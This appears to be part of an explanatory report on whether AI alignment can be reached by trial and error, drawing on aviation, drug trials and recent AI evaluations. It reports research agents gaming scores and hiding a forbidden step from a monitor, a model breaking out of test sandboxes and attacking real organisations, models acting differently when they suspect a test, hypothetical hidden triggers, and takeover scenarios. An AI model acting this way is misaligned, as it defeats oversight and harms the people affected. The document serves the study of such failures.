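The model also suggests that an average can be a misleading measure of progress. In one simulated design with seven parts, six could be improved by changing at most two parts at a time, but improving the seventh meant changing four. The seventh part eventually accounted for most of the total cost, which then stayed level for long periods and dropped suddenly when a rare change succeeded. If one requirement for safe AI is much harder to make progress on than the rest, rapid progress on the others is a poor guide to when developers will meet it.

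### Airliners and medicines

Trial and error has made flying much safer. Researchers at MIT estimated in 2024 that a passenger's chance of being killed on a commercial flight was one in 350,000 between 1968 and 1977, and one in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Safety has kept improving even though the easiest faults were fixed long ago. IATA's *People, Technology, and Standards Together will Drive Safety Improvements* (2026), a release from the airlines' trade association, reports one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights, compared with one for every 3.5 million a decade ago.

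Single years vary much more. The UN's aviation agency counted 2.2 accidents of all kinds per million departures in 2025, down from 2.6 in 2024, but deaths rose from 296 to 387, as Попов (2026) reports in *Количество авиакатастроф в 2025 году сократилось на 13%*.

The aviation industry can learn from crashes because people are usually still alive to investigate them, and airlines can then change every similar aircraft. But even this learning is incomplete. Airways' *IATA Raises Concern Over Missing Accident Reports* (2026) quotes IATA's safety director as saying that only about half of investigated accidents receive a final report.

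Drug development has some of the best tests in any field, including trials that randomly assign thousands of patients to a new drug or an alternative, yet most candidates fail. According to the industry group BIO, from 2011 to 2020, 52% of drugs that entered human trials passed the first phase, which mainly tests safety. Only 29% of those passed the second, usually the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients. Of the drugs that passed the second phase, 58% passed the third, and regulators approved 91% of the drugs then submitted to them. Multiplying these rates gives an overall approval rate of about 8% for drugs that entered human trials.

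Those drugs had already done well in laboratory and animal tests, so success in an early test was a poor guide to success in patients. The industry still produces useful drugs because it can try about thirteen candidates for each approval. If it could try only one, with the same candidates and tests, its chance of success would be 8%.

### Why surviving technologies mislead

People who argue from the history of technology usually pick technologies that are still in use. Suppose engineers try to make 100 dangerous technologies safe by trial and error, succeed with 30 and abandon the rest. Anyone who later studies the technologies still in use will find that trial and error worked every time, although it failed for 70 of the original 100. Aircraft, cars and electricity show that the method can work on very complicated systems, but not how often it does.

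The historical record is biased because it cannot include a failure that left nobody to study it. Any society that looks back will find that no technology has yet killed everyone, whether the chance of that happening was one in a million or one in two.

Pessimists also choose their examples selectively. *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, by an alignment researcher, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares describe accidents with nuclear reactors and spacecraft but never mention the reactors that worked or the spacecraft that returned safely. A fair estimate would have to be based on a list of attempts compiled before anyone knew the outcomes, as the drug figures roughly are.

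### The first critical try

Yudkowsky and Soares think the history of engineering is a poor guide to *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes the central passage of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. They argue that before a certain point, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop developers from changing its goals. After that point, it "must never try to kill us, because it would succeed". Developers can test their methods only before that point, but the methods have to work after it, on the first try.

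Carlsmith's *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) points out that having only one try isn't alarming in itself. The first sip from a bottle of water is a critical try, because a drinker killed by poison couldn't learn from the mistake, but poison is very unlikely. People also get some difficult things right the first time, such as landing on the moon, after working on enough similar problems at lower stakes. The argument therefore also needs the claim that developers can't learn enough about a dangerous AI from safer ones.

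Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) defends this claim with examples from two space missions. The Viking 1 lander could receive new software from Earth, so engineers could correct some faults after launch. In November 1982, after six years on Mars, it received an update meant to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could then no longer receive updates, including one to undo the mistake.

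The second mission, Mars Observer, cost $813 million and launched in 1992. NASA lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. Vacuum chamber tests on Earth could not fully reproduce such a long, slow leak in zero gravity.

One reader objected that more care before launch could have prevented the Viking error. Mars Observer is the better comparison because the mission itself created the conditions that mattered. But neither case shows how often missions fail, and other missions succeeded.

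Yudkowsky questions whether developers can learn enough from experiments on weaker AIs, though he doesn't say such experiments are useless. In *AGI Ruin*, he gives an example of how long ordinary learning can take. For decades, most neural networks used a function called a sigmoid inside each unit, which passed gradients poorly through many layers. Researchers eventually replaced it with max(x, 0), which is far simpler and works much better. He says that with 100 years to work on alignment, he wouldn't call any of its difficulties impossible, but he expects developers to face the first critical try with methods that are the equivalent of sigmoids.

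### Small steps from systems people have studied

Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, see no reason to expect a sharp line between "before" and "after". They point to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through a similar middle range, in which the AIs can resist control in some circumstances but not others and people can still correct them. They add that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw problems and fixed them.

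This is good evidence that developers can fix faults they notice, but weaker evidence that they can fix faults a model has a reason to hide.

Gyges describes AI development as a search outward from existing systems. Gyges says developers only need to understand those systems well enough to take the next step, just as a civil engineer can judge whether a bridge will hold without listing every possible arrangement of steel and concrete. Gyges grants that this approach could go very wrong if researchers badly misjudged the size of a step or how well they understood the system they started from.

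Experts have misjudged the results of tests before. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, and the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. The designers had a much better theory of their bomb than anyone has of a large neural network.

The size of a step also depends on what one measures. A modest amount of extra training changes a network's weights only slightly, but it might give an AI the last skill it needs to escape control. A reader defending Yudkowsky argued in a comment on the review that even if abilities grow smoothly, lessons from AIs that can't take over still have to hold for AIs that can.

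Carlsmith suggests trying to avoid the critical try by keeping the rest of the world strong enough that no single AI could take over. He thinks this is worth attempting, but people might need other superintelligent AIs to defend them against a superintelligent hacker, and all of these AIs might be able to take over together. Developers could make that harder by preventing the AIs from coordinating, though he doubts this would work for long on highly superintelligent ones.

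### Whether failures appear in time

A sudden change in behaviour can sometimes be seen coming. In 1942, Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago built the first nuclear reactor by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. If each fission causes k more on average, and k is below 1, one fission leads to a total of 1/(1 − k), which is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. Once k passes 1, the reaction grows without an outside source. At 1.01 it multiplies about 20,000-fold in a thousand generations. A tiny increase in k can therefore turn a reaction that dies out into one that runs away, but the group could tell how close they were because their neutron counts rose as k approached 1.

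An AI that plans ahead might give no such warning. On the earlier scale, where a successful takeover is worth 100 to the AI and a failed one 0, an AI that values continued human control at 50 gains from an attempt only if its chance of success is above 50%. If successive models with these values have chances of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 60%, the first four behave well and the fifth attempts a takeover. Developers would see no change in behaviour before that attempt, even though abilities had risen with each model.

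The reviewer finds this pattern unlikely because an early model would have to care only about taking over and identify so closely with later models that it was willing to wait for them. The reviewer expects that any tendency to act covertly would change gradually from one model to the next, so smaller incidents would reveal it first. Some AIs might also act before they were likely to succeed. In the example, an AI that valued human control at 5 would already gain from an attempt with a 10% chance of success, and nine in ten such attempts would leave people with a failed takeover to study. An AI that expected developers to replace it soon would also have a reason to act early.

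The two sides disagree about whether misaligned AIs will usually make survivable mistakes before catastrophic ones. If they do, small steps give developers many chances to learn, as in aviation. But if the dangerous ones behave well until they can win a conflict with humans, small steps don't help unless developers can detect the problem another way, such as by examining the network's internal workings.

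Early failures may also come from AIs that differ from the most dangerous ones. Another commenter under the review imagines that scheming AIs below some level of ability get caught, while those above it reliably stay hidden until they are much more capable and can take over. Researchers could then study only the less capable schemers, and the methods that caught those might fail on the more capable ones. The commenter still expects researchers to be able to study some reasonably similar schemers in advance, but warns that rapid progress might leave little time to do so.

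Developers also have to act on the warnings they get. According to a commenter under Yudkowsky's post, at least two people had worked out in classified Soviet reports how a Chernobyl-type reactor could explode under the conditions in which one later did. The authorities thought the technical fix too expensive for such a risk, so the manuals just forbade operators to let the reactor get close to those conditions. To follow that rule, operators needed a number that the control room didn't display and that a computer in another building had to calculate.

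## What tests of current AI systems show about reaching alignment by search

Developers can test an AI system for a known fault before it causes an accident, then change the training and test again. For faults that a test can measure, this makes alignment a search in which the test checks each attempt. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that run such searches themselves.

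### Agents that search for training methods

The study covers ten faults that public benchmarks already measure. They include deception, sycophancy, power-seeking and giving in to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests. For each fault, the researchers picked an open model of 2 to 7 billion weights that had plenty of room to improve. The search then went as follows:

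1. Four agents surveyed earlier research on the fault.
2. Five other agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on the fault in parallel. Each read the survey and the results so far, then wrote a short paper proposing a training method.
3. A monitor read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
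5. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks and posted the result where all five agents could see it.
6. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped rising.

The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. If a perfect result is 1, a rise from 0.4 to 0.7 scores 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0, so a method had to improve the model's results on every benchmark to score above 0. The evaluator also disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

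Scores improved for all ten faults. The best methods achieved 96% of the possible improvement for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success), 82% for deception, 67% for jailbreaks and 41% for power-seeking. Sycophancy was the hardest fault to fix, at 26%.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people to propose methods. All had at least a year of experience in technical AI safety, with an average of 2.5 years, and had written a paper on at least one of the faults. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For jailbreaks, the best human idea achieved 10% of the possible improvement.

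The researchers acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The people never saw how their ideas scored and could not revise them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it was partly due to luck. In a more informative comparison, the researchers started 30 new searches from the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups of searches did about equally well. The starting point apparently mattered much less than the many rounds of trial and scoring that followed.

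Those rounds depended on benchmarks, because the agents needed scores to decide which methods to keep and build on. They would have no such scores for a fault that nobody has learned to measure. When the researchers stopped the agents from reading one another's results on sycophancy, the improvement fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Removing the survey of earlier research lowered the improvement from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the sizes of these drops are uncertain, but a search would plausibly do worse without feedback or accumulated knowledge.

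### Transfer to new tests and larger models

A method might raise the benchmark scores without fixing the fault, so for each fault the researchers withheld from the agents one benchmark that tested the same kind of misbehaviour in a different setting. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, the agents' benchmarks used ordinary text and the withheld one used an assistant that operates software tools. The top-scoring method beat the original model on the withheld benchmark for all ten faults.

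The researchers then applied one method per fault to a model between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted. The hidden benchmark is a less independent test here because they had chosen these methods partly for their results on it. They also tested the models with Petri, an automated audit in which another AI invents scenarios and talks to the model. They had not used Petri to choose any of the methods, and the trained models did better on it than the originals for almost every fault and length of conversation.

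The models in these transfer tests had at most about 14 billion weights. In an early study closer to current practice, Claude Sonnet 5 searched for training data to improve an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had achieved 65% of the possible improvement on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet's best attempt used only about 2,400 training examples.

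A weaker AI can therefore help correct a stronger one, at least for known faults. But this time the search optimised the audit itself, and the unfinished model had already had some alignment training. The researchers also did not test whether any of the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is a serious omission because harmless fine-tuning can easily damage safety.

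### When a score parts from what it stands for

A benchmark is only a proxy for what developers want. Suppose each method's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves of equal width. If a method scores four points above average, its expected quality is only two points above average, and the other two points are error. Trying more methods raises the winner's true quality and its error equally. In a harsher case, called extremal Goodhart, pushing the score to its limit stops improving quality at all.

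In one extra run of the study, on sycophancy, the agents could use only methods that a language model judged sufficiently novel. The winning method did at least as well on the benchmarks as the one from the ordinary search, but worse in the Petri audit. The same restriction produced a method for power-seeking that did much better in the audit. Benchmarks can thus give similar scores to methods that differ in how well they fix the fault. The researchers used several benchmarks because they found that improving the score on just one did not produce results that generalised.

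Some agents deliberately exploited errors in the score. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of three points, the best of 20 submissions of the same method will be about 5.6 points too high on average. Other agents imitated a benchmark in their training data or tried to hide a forbidden step from the monitor. None of the detected cheating produced a method that the researchers reported, but they warn that these agents were not trying hard to escape detection.

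A score can be useful even if it doesn't fully match the requirement, as with the weak checkers in programming contests. In the main searches, audit results improved as benchmark scores rose, so at this level of optimisation, selecting for the proxies still moved the search in roughly the right direction.

### Results across model generations

Companies repeatedly test and retrain their models, from one model to the next. Anthropic tests its models in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an isolated environment meant to limit what a model can reach. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the later Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in 3.1%.

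This is a twelvefold fall, most of it between Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5. Progress has not been steady, though, as Anthropic judged Mythos 5 slightly less aligned than the earlier Mythos Preview.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

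XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that later models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains the change. If training explains it, the search is working, but if awareness does, the models may have become better at recognising when they are being tested.

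### Models that suspect a test

Newer models often suspect they are being tested. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic has a narrower measure, based on the model's internal signals, of how often awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that this happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

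How much this matters depends on how the models behave when they don't suspect a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 3.1% of scenarios overall, but never when it suspects a test. Its misbehavior rate in the remaining scenarios would be about 5% (3.1/57) if it were suspicious in 43% of scenarios, and about 78% (3.1/4) if it were suspicious in 96%. These figures come from different tests, so neither result is an estimate for Mythos 5.2. But a low overall rate reveals little unless developers also measure how suspicion affects behavior, and cheema argues that Anthropic has published little or nothing about the size or direction of that effect.

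The direction is uncertain because a model may also behave worse when it believes that nothing is real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, and they recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even when the model thinks the setting is simulated. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is much weaker evidence of alignment, since a schemer would behave well too.

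### Failures too rare to sample

A model can pass every test and still fail on rare occasions, even if it never detects that it is being tested. If each test has a probability p of showing a failure, the chance of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. With p at 0.3% and n at 1,000, this is about 5%, so a thousand tests without a failure can't confidently rule out a failure rate just below 0.3%. That rate would produce about 3,000 failures in a million uses.

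In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on work at the Alignment Research Center, Hilton (2025) argues that developers should care even about failures too rare to appear in a billion samples, because they may become common when conditions change. In Hilton's example, a model checks every input for signs that the year is 2032, behaving well until then and completely differently afterwards. Testers could feed it fake newspapers from 2032, but an intelligent model might detect an inconsistency and infer that it was being tested. A system's first real chance to take over, the first critical try, would be a similar change of conditions.

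Suppose the model behaves badly when three details all match, and each matches in one test document in 10,000, independently of the others. All three match in one document in 10^12, so a billion samples have about a 0.1% chance of including one. In 2032, all three might match in nearly every document. A researcher who could look inside the model and find this trigger could measure how often each detail matches and multiply the probabilities. Testers could randomise the details they were unsure of, such as the president's name, instead of writing a convincing newspaper. They could then estimate how often the trigger would fire and choose a model in which it never did.

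Hilton and colleagues tested several ways of estimating such probabilities on very small language models of up to four layers. In place of a catastrophe, they used an event with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000: the model choosing one particular word as its most likely output. Each method could use only about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model, and the researchers checked the estimates against a billion runs.

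- *Importance sampling* draws inputs that make the event more likely, then corrects for the change. If an input is 1,000 times as common in the new sample as in normal use, each failure it causes counts as a thousandth of a failure.
- *Quadratic logit decomposition* splits the model's final internal signals into two parts and recombines parts from different runs. A hundred thousand runs give ten billion combinations, and a sorting method avoids checking them one by one. It assumes that the two parts are independent.

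Importance sampling did best, and quadratic logit decomposition beat plain sampling. Hilton still expects methods that analyze a model's internals to matter more in the end. Importance sampling has to find inputs that bring the model closer to failure, and a well-hidden trigger may leave no sign of which inputs those are. His group has since turned to theory, and conjectures that for anything random sampling can estimate, some method that uses the model's structure can do at least as well. No one has yet shown that such methods work for catastrophic behaviour in a large model.

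Anthropic's records contain a milder case of a rare failure that depended on unusual conditions. After four incidents in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an automatic scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. In all four, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Four cases in 9.2 million is a tiny rate, but little can be inferred from it about how often Claude would misbehave if that error were common.

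### Two readings of the record

Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who often criticises the company's assessments, tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). These assessments suggest that developers find faults, train against them and get models that misbehave less, and the sandbox results and automated searches both support this. But "low" also reflects less confidence than Anthropic's earlier "very low" rating of the risk of catastrophic harm, which it changed to "low" for Mythos 5.1 because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

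Many people who work on the newest systems are much less confident. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would be able to trick them, and that many current safety methods would then stop working.

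Both readings could be correct, because they concern different models. Anthropic's published results describe systems that it judged safe enough to release, while the employees are worried about stronger ones that the companies have held back. Results from released models alone would look reassuring even if the unreleased models were getting worse. The employees' account covers the unreleased models, but it comes from anonymous sources and gives no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how often those models misbehave or whether retraining is helping.

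AISI holds that "alignment is not solved". Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that people need to be able to track what AI agents do in use, since developers can't yet guarantee that the agents will behave as intended. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, but that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, because the company is also responsible for how it uses its own models.
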